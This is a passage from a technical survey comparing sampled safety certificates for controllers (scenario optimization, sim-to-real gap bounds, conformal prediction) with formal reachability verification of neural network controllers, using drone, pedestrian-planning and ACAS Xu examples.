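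As shown earlier, a wrong guess about the population does not invalidate the certificate. Campi and colleagues call this the "separation principle", and it applies only when the scenarios are real observations. If the engineer draws them from an assumed wind model, a mistake in that model does affect the certificate.

The controller can also change the distribution, as in the earlier example of a safety filter that steered the system into new states. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies scenario programs with this feedback.

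### Guarantees for a whole set of distributions

A distributionally robust scenario program has to satisfy the chance constraint under every distribution in a set that the engineer specifies. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024), the engineer samples from a nominal distribution P̂ and applies the ordinary theorem with a violation level below ε, chosen so that V ≤ ε under every distribution in the set.

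How much stricter the violation level must be depends on how the engineer describes the set of distributions. If the set contains every distribution within total variation distance D of P̂, the level drops from ε to ε − D, so no violations are allowed once D reaches ε. If instead no distribution in the set makes any event more than M times as likely as it is under P̂, then V is at most M times its nominal value, so a level of ε/M is enough.

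Heinlein and colleagues compared several such descriptions on 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each description, they chose the nominal distribution that made the set as small as possible. The total variation distance was 0.24, which exceeds ε = 0.01, so no positive violation level remained for the nominal distribution. The likelihood ratio had M = 2.05, which reduced the allowed violation level from 0.01 to 0.0049. For a convex program with ten variables and β = 10⁻⁵, that reduction raises the number of scenarios from 2,942 to about 6,000.

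That takes little computation, but the example has only one uncertain number. Suppose the nominal distribution gives each of 64 independent gusts a standard deviation 10% above the true one. Then M = 1.1⁶⁴, or about 446, and a test without failures needs about 513,000 runs instead of 1,146. M is also infinite if anything can happen in reality that cannot happen under P̂, such as the December icing. The engineer therefore has to sample from a distribution with wide tails, which is possible in a simulator but not with recorded flights.

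Madhusudanarao and Singh (2024), in *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems*, use the same kind of set and contrast it with an older approach based on the Prohorov distance. Roughly, two distributions are within Prohorov distance r if one can be turned into the other by moving every scenario by at most r, except for a fraction r that may move anywhere. The older approach requires the decision to work for every scenario within r of each sampled one, so it covers a change in the wind that alters each flight slightly, even if the likelihood ratio is infinite. The fraction that may move anywhere adds r to the limit on V. Each sample also contributes infinitely many constraints, which generally makes the program intractable.

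### Measuring the gap between simulator and machine

If a simulator omits a failure, running more simulations will not reveal it. One remedy is to measure the simulator's errors against the real machine and add them to the simulation as disturbances. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* for a four-legged robot and for a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible robot laboratory. They modelled both robots as a unicycle, a point with a position and a heading that can drive forward and turn.

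Akella and colleagues sent each robot to a random position, applied a random command, and compared its next state with the model's prediction. The gap is the largest observed error, which is the solution of a scenario program with one variable. For the wheeled robot, 600 observations gave a gap of 0.198, which covers at least 99.5% of one-step errors with 95% confidence. For the four-legged robot, the gap from 100 observations covers at least 97% with the same confidence. They argue, but do not prove, that moving the robot to a new random position makes successive observations practically independent.

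They then simulated the unicycle with an error drawn uniformly from a ball of this radius at every step, and searched for controllers that, with 95% confidence, would succeed in at least 99% of random obstacle courses. The chosen controllers completed all 40 hardware runs on the wheeled robot and all 10 on the four-legged one. These runs alone support V ≤ 7.2% for the wheeled robot and V ≤ 25.9% for the four-legged one, each at β = 0.05.

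The simulated 99% is not guaranteed on the hardware. The error stays within the gap on 99.5% of single steps, but a run can last 200 steps. Since 200 × 0.5% is 100%, every run could in principle contain an error larger than the gap.

Drawing the errors at random also understates the harm they can do, because random errors largely cancel out. If the controller corrected nothing, random errors would typically cause a drift of about six times the gap in any one direction after 200 steps. A wheel that always pulled left by the full gap would cause a drift of 200 times the gap. Feedback reduces both drifts, but a simulation with random errors never tests the constant pull.

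Estimates of the gap between the simulator and the real machine also rely on the other assumptions. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that the gap differs between environments, so a gap measured on one floor may not hold on another. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) lets the gap vary with the state and the input, which avoids applying the largest error everywhere. But the paper compares a simple model with a detailed simulator, so its result applies to the real machine only if that simulator is accurate.

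### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Newer work uses real runs to correct the simulator's average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tests a robot on n objects both in reality and in simulation, and on N further objects in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate of the robot's average real score is

(average simulated score on the N objects) + (average of real minus simulated score on the n objects).

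If the simulator overestimates performance by 0.1 on average, the second term subtracts 0.1, so the simulator only has to predict which objects are harder than others.

A policy trained to pick up a tomato was tested on other objects, using 60 paired objects, each with five real runs, and up to 700 simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. The 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real runs alone. Getting the narrower interval without a simulator would have taken over 25% more hardware trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving in hardware trials was just over 20%. When that policy was tested only on easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator didn't help.

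The method's proof assumes that the paired and the simulated objects come from the same distribution. In their experiment, Badithela and colleagues used mostly toy kitchen items as the paired objects and took the others from an online library of 3D models. They removed library objects that had no real counterpart and acknowledge that a suitable common collection does not yet exist. If the remaining library objects are easier to grasp than the paired ones, the second term does not correct for the difference. *Beyond Binary Success* applies the same estimator with simulated scenes reconstructed from images.

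These intervals are for average scores and are far too wide to certify rare failures. A simple inequality shows why more simulation cannot fix this:

V in reality ≤ V in simulation + P(the real run fails but the simulated one passes).

Only paired runs give information about the last term. If the simulator agrees with reality in all 60 pairs, the 90% confidence upper bound on that term is still 3.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% with β = 10⁻⁵ takes 1,146 pairs with no disagreement, and 1,146 real runs without a failure would alone certify V ≤ 1%. Simulation can therefore replace real tests for small ε only if the engineer has some other reason to trust the simulator.

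### Testing again on the same scenarios

If a controller fails its test, the engineer will normally improve it and test again. Even with fresh scenarios, the engineer then has to divide β among the tests, as in sequential probabilistic validation. This correction is called the union bound. Akella and colleagues went through at least ten controllers for each robot. With ten tests at β = 0.05 each, the chance that at least one bad controller passes can be as high as about 40%. Testing each controller at β/10 brings this back to at most 5% and raises the number of runs from 299 to 528. (They also ran the final controllers in 20,000 simulated scenarios, which makes a lucky pass very unlikely here.)

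Other methods build the repetition into the algorithm and need the same correction. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) looks for a set of states that the system maps back into itself, tests the set on sampled states and repeats until the bound on V is low enough. *Optimization under Uncertainty in the Era of Big Data and Deep Learning* (2019) describes repetitive scenario design, which alternates between solving a small scenario program and checking whether the solution is feasible, because checking a solution on many samples takes less computation than optimizing over them.

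Reusing the same scenarios is riskier, and the risk depends on what the engineer learns from each test. Suppose a colleague keeps the test flights secret and answers only "passed" or "failed", and the engineer stops at the first pass. The engineer then designs a tenth controller only after nine answers of "failed", so the answers leading to it are always the same. The ten candidates are in effect fixed in advance, and the union bound applies with β/10. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, one batch of 1,375 flights is enough for all ten rounds.

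If the colleague also reports how many flights failed, the next design can depend on that number. Each round can then lead to up to N redesigns, so there are about N⁹ possible tenth controllers. A union bound over them requires about 9,300 flights, compared with 13,750 for ten fresh batches. If the engineer sees which flights failed and why, the number of possible redesigns is practically unlimited and the union bound gives no useful guarantee. Those flights are now design data, and only fresh flights or a compression bound can certify the result.

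### Failures that matter more, and winds that somebody chooses

V counts a scratched landing gear the same as a crash into a crowd. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) bounds a quantile of the cost, called value-at-risk, but this also does not measure how bad the worst runs are.

The engineer can certify different kinds of failure separately, but the serious ones need a much smaller ε. Suppose a scratch costs $1,000 and a crash into people does $10 million of harm. With ε = 0.01 for both, the expected harm per flight is at most $10 from scratches and $100,000 from crashes. Lowering the limit for crashes to $10 requires ε = 10⁻⁶, which at β = 10⁻⁵ means about 11.5 million flights without such a crash.

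An adversary who picks one particular wind sequence does not draw it from P. The total variation distance between that choice and any continuous distribution is 1, so the shifted bound becomes V ≤ ε + 1, which is always true because V is a probability.

Random testing is particularly poor at finding such a sequence when a scenario contains many numbers. The 64 gusts have 192 components. If these are independent standard normal variables, the vector's length is almost always close to √192, or 13.9, but its component along any one direction rarely exceeds 3. Suppose the drone crashes when the component along one particular direction exceeds 5. This happens in about one flight in 3.5 million, so a random test of realistic size will almost certainly miss it. An adversary who knows the direction can cause a crash with a wind sequence only about 36% as large as a typical one. *Scenario approach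 for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar, 2019) examines how this phenomenon, called concentration of measure, affects scenario programs in high dimensions.

A sampled guarantee can still cover a limited adversary. The engineer counts a scenario as failed if any change to it of size r or less makes the drone crash, the same requirement as in the Prohorov approach. With confidence 1 − β, the drone then withstands every such change in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new flights. Finding the worst change for each sampled flight is difficult. If the engineer uses an optimizer that can miss it, some flights can count as passed when they should have failed, and β does not cover that error.

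## Scenario bounds and conformal prediction compared

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to a trained predictor's output, using cases held out from training. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in machine learning from the late 1990s. Control engineers now use it for many of the same purposes as the scenario approach, and in the simplest case the two methods give identical bounds.

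### A margin for a trained predictor

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a delivery robot has a network that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The engineer then takes four steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the data and freeze it.
2. Choose a score that measures how wrong a prediction is, here the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
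3. Compute the score for N fresh cases, called the calibration set.
4. Sort the N scores and use the p-th smallest as the threshold q, where p is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses the engineer accepts.

The robot then draws a disk of radius q around each predicted position. The disk contains the pedestrian with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. With N = 99 and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds q only in the top ten places, so the disk misses with probability 10%. A useless network gets the same guarantee, but with a very large disk. If p exceeds N, as it does for α = 0.01 with fewer than 99 cases, no finite radius is large enough.

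### Coverage on average, and for the calibration set in hand

The 10% is an average over calibration sets as well as over pedestrians, which statisticians call marginal coverage. But the engineer has only one calibration set, and the robot uses the resulting threshold for every pedestrian it meets. Let V be the probability that a new score exceeds this threshold, and let k = N − p be the number of calibration scores above it. If the scores are i.i.d. and continuous, V has a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, and its mean is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

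A calibration-conditional guarantee has the same form as a scenario bound, V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) compares such guarantees with classical tolerance regions, for which statisticians had known the Beta law since the 1940s. In the example with 99 scores, V exceeds 10% for about 46% of calibration sets and 15% for about 6%. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of V's distribution across calibration sets, while the tail shows how often unlucky sets occur. To claim V ≤ 10% with 95% confidence, the engineer must use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

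Neither guarantee holds for each kind of pedestrian separately. If one pedestrian in ten is a running child, the disk could miss every running child, cover everyone else, and still achieve 90% coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) notes that no finite calibration set can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution.

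### A scenario program with one variable

Choosing the threshold is the same as solving

minimize q, subject to sᵢ ≤ q for all but the k largest scores sᵢ.

This is a convex scenario program with d = 1 and k discarded scenarios. Moving the threshold down one rank discards one more scenario. The factor C(k + d − 1, k) in the general discarding bound equals 1 here, and the bound holds with equality:

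P{V > ε} = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

If the threshold is the largest score, then k = 0 and P{V > ε} = (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is the zero-failure bound again. With N = 1,146 and ε = 0.01, this is 10⁻⁵. Lower thresholds from the same 1,146 scores give:

| Discarded scores k | Average V | Share of calibration sets with V above 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.013% |
| 5 | 0.52% | 2.8% |
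| 10 | 0.96% | 41% |

The last row shows the threshold that the standard conformal rule selects for α = 0.01. If each robot has its own calibration set, this rule gives 99% coverage on average across the robots, but coverage is below 99% for 41% of them.

Some conformal methods need more calibration scores than others to reach the calibration-conditional guarantee. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a variant that raises the quantile level by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, this variant needs more than 57,000 scores to give a finite threshold, while the exact formula needs 1,146.

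The engineer has to choose k before seeing the scores. For reachable tubes, Lin and Bansal instead fixed the threshold and counted the failures. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* shows that a conformal derivation from such a count is valid only if it divides β by N + 1. With 1,500 test runs and β = 10⁻⁹, the division raised the average limit on V from 2.26% to 2.80%. Lin and Bansal's formula is still correct without it, because counting failures at a fixed threshold is an ordinary held-out test.

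### The proofs in both directions

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) prove the link formally in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. They start from the one-variable program and use scenario theory to derive both conformal guarantees. The marginal guarantee follows from the mean of V, and the calibration-conditional guarantee follows from the full distribution of V.

In the other direction, they start from a fully supported convex program with d variables. They add a new scenario to the N sampled ones, solve the program with all N + 1, and use g(θ, δ) at that solution as each scenario's score. The d support constraints have the highest scores because the solution lies on their boundaries and strictly inside the others. If the original solution violates the new scenario's constraint, that scenario must be among these d, so ranking the scores gives E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1),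 the average bound Calafiore and Campi proved in 2005. The conformal argument does not recover the stronger 2008 theorem. It also isn't split conformal prediction, because the new scenario helps determine the solution used to compute the scores.

Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extends this direction to programs with k discarded scenarios. Suppose that at most ζ of the retained scenarios are needed to reproduce the decision. If the decision violates a new scenario, then adding that scenario to the sample must lead the algorithm either to discard it or to use it in determining the decision. Hence

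E[V] ≤ (k + ζ)/(N + 1),

even if the problem is not convex. This is again only an average bound.

The result also requires that deleting any other retained scenario leaves the decision unchanged. Calafiore notes that not every removal rule ensures this. Suppose the engineer draws three numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, then discards one so that the interval spanning the other two is as short as possible. The formula would give an average V of at most 3/4, but the true average is 7/8. The rule fails the condition because, in a larger sample, deleting a number inside the chosen interval can make a different interval the shortest.

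### Dividing the risk among modules

Calafiore also gives a rule for combining separate certificates, such as one for each prediction step. If module j has V ≤ εⱼ with confidence 1 − βⱼ, then the probability that at least one module fails is at most the sum of the εⱼ, with confidence 1 minus the sum of the βⱼ. This holds however the modules depend on one another.

He tested the rule on a four-step prediction with 120 calibration runs and a total risk limit of 22%. When he allotted more of the risk to the later steps, a simple planner could apply an average input of 0.349, and the output exceeded its limit with an average probability of 1.7%. When he allotted more to the earlier steps, these figures fell to 0.237 and 0.25%. The certificates had 92.6% confidence in both cases.

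On average, only about 6% of trajectories left the predicted range at one or more steps, far below the certified 22%. The engineer could instead give each run a single score, its largest error over the four steps, and discard the six largest scores. The average V would then be 5.8%, and the limit at the same confidence would be 9.1%. Dividing the error at each step by a weight chosen in advance would still allow different margins at different steps.

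### Calibrating a predictor or optimizing a decision

In control, conformal prediction usually calibrates a finished predictor, and a planner then treats the resulting prediction region as an obstacle. The scenario approach certifies the decision the optimizer computes from the sample, such as a set of controller gains. The division isn't strict, since *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) uses conformal prediction to solve optimization problems with chance constraints.

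Split conformal prediction adjusts only one number, so an engineer who wants an ellipse instead of a disk has to choose its shape using other data. In *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) use a scenario program with discarding to choose the shape and the size from the same data. They predicted a vehicle's position three seconds ahead from 2,000 calibration points, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. Their ellipses had an average area of 5.64, compared with 6.82 when half the points determined the shape and the other half the threshold.

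For regions made of three ellipses, the average areas were 2.76 and 2.79, so the joint method had almost no advantage. The joint method also relied on a heuristic without a formal guarantee in this case, and its median computing time was 26 to 59 seconds, while the split method took less than 10 milliseconds.

### Planning around pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combines a neural network that predicts pedestrians' paths with a predictive controller. At each step, the controller keeps the robot away from every predicted position by at least a safe distance plus the conformal radius for that prediction. If the controller always finds a plan, the method gives a marginal guarantee that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

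They calibrated each step at α/T to cover a run of T steps. The first simulation used α = 0.05, T = 20 and 2,000 calibration trajectories, so each radius was the fifth-largest of 2,000 errors. The pedestrians stayed inside all the disks in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 95%.

In the second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues had divided α by 30 although the run had 60 steps, and they let the planner relax the distance requirement when necessary, so their theorem does not strictly cover this experiment. The test runs alone support V ≤ 4.7% with β = 0.05.

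Their theorem assumes that the robot does not influence the pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. They calibrated one radius on runs without this reaction and got about 0.54. With the reaction, the pedestrian's path stayed within that radius in almost no runs, although the target was 90%. (Leaving the predicted region is not a collision, since this pedestrian was avoiding the car.)

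Their own method starts with a large radius and remeasures the errors after each change of plan. It also adds an allowance for the pedestrian's response to the next change, using the same update rule as their safety filter described earlier. The radius settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. In a second simulation with six quadrotors, every method avoided all collisions, so the result doesn't show whether the allowance made the flights safer. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) uses a version of conformal prediction that adjusts its threshold during operation, which generally gives only time-averaged guarantees.

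### Shared assumptions and the choice of method

Both methods require the new case to come from the same distribution as the sample. Average guarantees need only exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the cases, including the new one, is equally likely. Guarantees with a confidence 1 − β require i.i.d. data. For example, suppose a company owns exactly 100 motors, tests 99 of them in random order and installs the last one. The data are exchangeable, so the last motor's error exceeds the 90th smallest tested error with probability 10%. But after the 99 tests, the one remaining motor's error is already determined, so V is either 0 or 1. V equals 1 with probability 10%, whereas under the Beta law it would exceed 20% with a probability of only about 0.3%.

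Split conformal prediction suits a trained predictor that needs only a margin, especially if a robust planner will use that margin. If the data also determine the shape of a region or the gains of a controller, the engineer needs a scenario bound with the correct d or k. For a frozen controller with a pass-or-fail requirement, a held-out test is simpler than either method.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* prefers scenario programs and held-out tests when confidence matters, partly because conformal prediction needed more data in the paper's experiments. But the choice of rank caused that difference. With 1,047 samples and a target of 5%, the conformal rule discards 51 scores, so V exceeds 5% for about 46% of calibration sets. The scenario program was set for a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ and discarded six, although the exact binomial condition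 would have allowed it to discard 15.

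## Sampled guarantees and formal reachability compared

Every sampled bound leaves a share ε of cases uncovered, while formal reachability is meant to cover them all. It computes a set that provably contains every state the modelled system can reach from a given set of starting states. If this set contains no unsafe state, the modelled system is safe for those starting states.

### Pushing a set through the loop

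For a neural network controller, the tool goes through three operations at each time step:

1. Take a set that contains all possible current states, such as a box.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output over the whole set.
3. Put the set, these bounds and the allowed disturbances through the plant model to get a set that contains every possible next state.

A network alternates weighted sums, which are easy to bound, with nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, max(0, z). If z is between −1 and 1, the ReLU lies between the lines 0 and (z + 1)/2. Carrying such bounds through all the layers gives two linear functions of the state that bound the network's output from below and above for every state in the set.

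These bounds are loose. At z = 0 the ReLU equals 0, but the upper line gives 0.5. Treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases removes the error, but 100 such neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so the tools split only some of the neurons.

### Why the sets grow

The error in one step's set carries into the next step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) distinguish two ways of passing the set on in *Closing the Loop*. Concrete reachability keeps only a numerical range for each variable after each step, while symbolic reachability keeps linear bounds in terms of the starting state, which preserves the relations between variables.

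A box bound on the controller's output discards how that output depends on the state, which can make the computed reachable set much too large. Let xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, with a controller that applies uₜ = −0.5xₜ, so the state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that bounds x and u separately must allow x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so its next interval runs from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its interval runs from about −58 to 58, while the true states lie within 0.001 of zero. Symbolic bounds keep the relation u = −0.5x and give the exact interval.

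The shape of the set can also cause errors. If the system rotates a square by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around the result is 1.41 times as wide as the square. Boxing the result again after every step makes the set 32 times too wide after ten steps, an effect called wrapping error. Because such errors compound, *Vancomycert* (2026) describes closed-loop verifiers as fundamentally limited to finite time horizons.

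Smaller sets give tighter bounds, so the tools often split the initial set and verify each piece separately. Cutting each of six uncertain states into eight ranges gives 262,144 pieces. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combined splitting with a faster bounding method and got results ten times tighter than an earlier one in half the time. Akinwande and colleagues' CLIPPER algorithm can also split the sets at later steps. Splitting at later steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, with 96 pieces in either case. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead adds sets computed backwards in time to the usual forward ones.

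### What the tools can verify in 2026

In the yearly ARCH competition, developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks and the same hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the latest results for neural network controllers, from four tools and 12 benchmarks. These are the results of three tools on six of the problems:

| Benchmark | States | Network (layers × neurons) | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
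| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

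A listed time means the tool proved the requirement, and "unknown" means it could not determine whether the requirement holds. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

The difficulty depends on more than the number of states. Docking has only four, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft, and it remained unsolved for another year. Balancing a pole on a cart also involves four states, but the controller acts 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified it only for an initial set 40% as wide as the original in each dimension, or 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe for an initial set 1% as wide as the original in each of the six uncertain states, or 10⁻¹² of the volume.

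Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. The competition's navigation task includes a network trained each way. CORA verified the set-trained network in 2 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the point-trained one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640.

Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on discrete-time versions of the benchmarks. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold, more than any other tool, but none of the six could handle the quadrotor or the docking problem. CORA's 33-second proof for the quadrotor applies to the continuous-time version, and continuous-time results do not automatically carry over to discrete time. Akinwande and colleagues say that current tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

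### The quadrotor, certified both ways

The quadrotor starts with each position and velocity component between −0.4 and 0.4, and has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. CORA's proof covers all of these starting states, so V = 0 for any distribution over them.

For a sampled certificate with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the engineer needs 1,146 simulated flights from random starts without a failure. If each flight takes a millisecond to simulate, that is about one second of computing. In the 33 seconds CORA took, the engineer could simulate 33,000 flights, which would support V ≤ 0.035%. But the initial set has six dimensions, so within this bound a cube of failing starts could still be 27% as wide as the set in every direction. Even with the 3.5 million flights that fit into CROWN-Reach's computing time, the cube could still be 12% as wide.

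The formal tools do not certify docking from the full initial set, but 1,146 simulated dockings without a violation would give V ≤ 1%.

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) uses samples to approximate the whole reachable set. The algorithm takes the convex hull of the sampled outcomes and pads it by a fixed distance. On a network verification task, it was more accurate and much faster than earlier methods. The result holds with high probability rather than with certainty. As with the Lipschitz argument for barrier functions, small padding requires many samples in high dimensions.

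### Point by point

| | Formal reachability | Sampled test of a frozen controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the claim covers | Every start and disturbance in a chosen set, up to a fixed time | All but a share ε of scenarios drawn from P, with confidence 1 − β |
| What the engineer must have | Equations for the plant, limits on the disturbances, the network's weights | A way to run the loop on independent scenarios |
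| More states | Looser sets, and many more pieces if the tool splits | Same N |
| Larger network | Looser bounds and more computing | Same N, slightly slower runs |
| Longer runs | Errors compound | Same N, longer runs |

Formal reachability analysis needs equations for the system, which rules out many systems. For example, a controller that steers by camera images depends on how light, surfaces and weather produce each image, and engineers rarely have a model of this that a formal tool can bound. A sampled test can include the camera without such a model.

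Failing to get a certificate also means different things in formal reachability and sampled testing. In reachability analysis, if the computed set overlaps the unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the states in the overlap. Proving a system unsafe requires an actual failing run, so CORA simulates random runs first. If one fails, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation is not rigorous. One confirmed failure refutes the claim that the system is always safe, but it is compatible with V ≤ ε. In a sampled test, too many failures can mean that V exceeds ε or that the sample was unlucky.

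Both certificates can be wrong about the machine if the model is wrong, and small modelling choices can change the result. In the competition's pendulum benchmark, the angle must be between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a network that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and it found a run that misses the deadline. The requirement also fails in the discrete-time version that Akinwande and colleagues used. All three results can be correct for their own models. A sampled test in a simulator would also depend on the choice of model, and only runs on a real pendulum can avoid that.

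In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested a verified neural controller on a real small racing car. Verification was strongly correlated with safe driving where the surroundings resembled the model. They also documented faults in the car's laser scanner.

### Collisions that 1.5 million simulations usually miss

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers proposed replacing a very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove the networks safe under ideal conditions: perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

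The tool works backwards from the collisions. Once a second, the networks choose one of five commands, and under a fixed command the aircraft's motion is linear, so the tool can compute exactly which states lead to a given set of collisions one second later. It keeps the states in which the network would have given that command, and repeats the step until it reaches aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin, or has no states left. To find the network's command, the tool rounds each state to a grid point and runs the network there. This avoids bounding the network layer by layer, a method in which rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can invalidate the result.

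The search usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting states without rounding, and the original networks failed too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into a collision.

For comparison, they simulated encounters with random starting states, in 100 batches of 1.5 million. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain no collisions. An engineer who ran one batch and saw no collisions could claim V ≤ 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 10⁻⁵. The claim would be correct, since V is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ under this distribution, but the engineer would need about 64 million simulations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

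The simulations were also misleading about when collisions can happen. In the closing-altitude case, no simulated collision had an ownship speed above 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

The formal search does not measure how often these collisions would occur in real traffic. Earlier simulations with realistic encounters and sensor noise estimated the probability of a near collision at about 10⁻⁴. An airline regulator needs such a rate to judge whether the system reduces risk overall. The individual failures are more useful to a designer. In one, the command changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as an input angle jumped from −π to π, which suggests what to repair.

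Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers a system with rounded inputs, so it would apply to an aircraft only if the engineer built the rounding into its system. They also checked for collisions only at one-second intervals.

### Combining proofs and samples

Formal tools need limits on the disturbances, and sampling can supply these limits when they are unknown, as they often are. Suppose an engineer records the wind during many drone flights and draws the smallest box around all the gusts. The box has six parameters, a lower and an upper limit for each of the three wind components. By the formula of Alamo and colleagues, 2,725 recorded flights are enough to claim, with β = 10⁻⁵, that every gust will stay inside the box in at least 99% of new flights.

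If a formal tool then proves that the drone is safe for all gusts in the box and all allowed starting states, V is at most 1% from every start, including one that an adversary picks. If the engineer retrains the network, they only have to repeat the proof, because the wind does not depend on the controller. However, the proof must cover the case where all 64 gusts are at their worst together, so it may fail for a drone that is safe in practice.

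In *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024) divide the work the same way for barrier functions. They split the state space into regions and enclose the dynamics in each region between two linear functions. Their linear program then enforces the barrier inequality for every state in a region and every sampled noise value, and the scenario theorem covers the noise values outside the sample. Because the program covers every state, the controller cannot steer into a small unchecked region, as it could if states were sampled. The computation required for the regions still grows with the number of state variables.

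A proof can also cover one component and leave the rest to sampling. In the chemical reactor example of Hertneck and colleagues, a proof showed that the planner tolerates a certain error, and random runs tested whether the network stayed within that error. VerSAILLE, a method described in *Vancomycert*, replaces the random runs with a second proof. It starts with a range of control actions that are provably safe for all time and uses that range to derive a condition on the network. Any network that meets the condition is safe for all time, and checking the condition requires analyzing only the network, not the whole control loop.

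Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, use formal reachability computation during training. They compute a sequence of sets that ends at the target. From any state in one set, some allowed input leads safely to the next, whatever the disturbance. They then train a network to steer towards the centre of the next set. The trained network is not guaranteed to pick a suitable input every time, so they certify the finished controller with conformal prediction.
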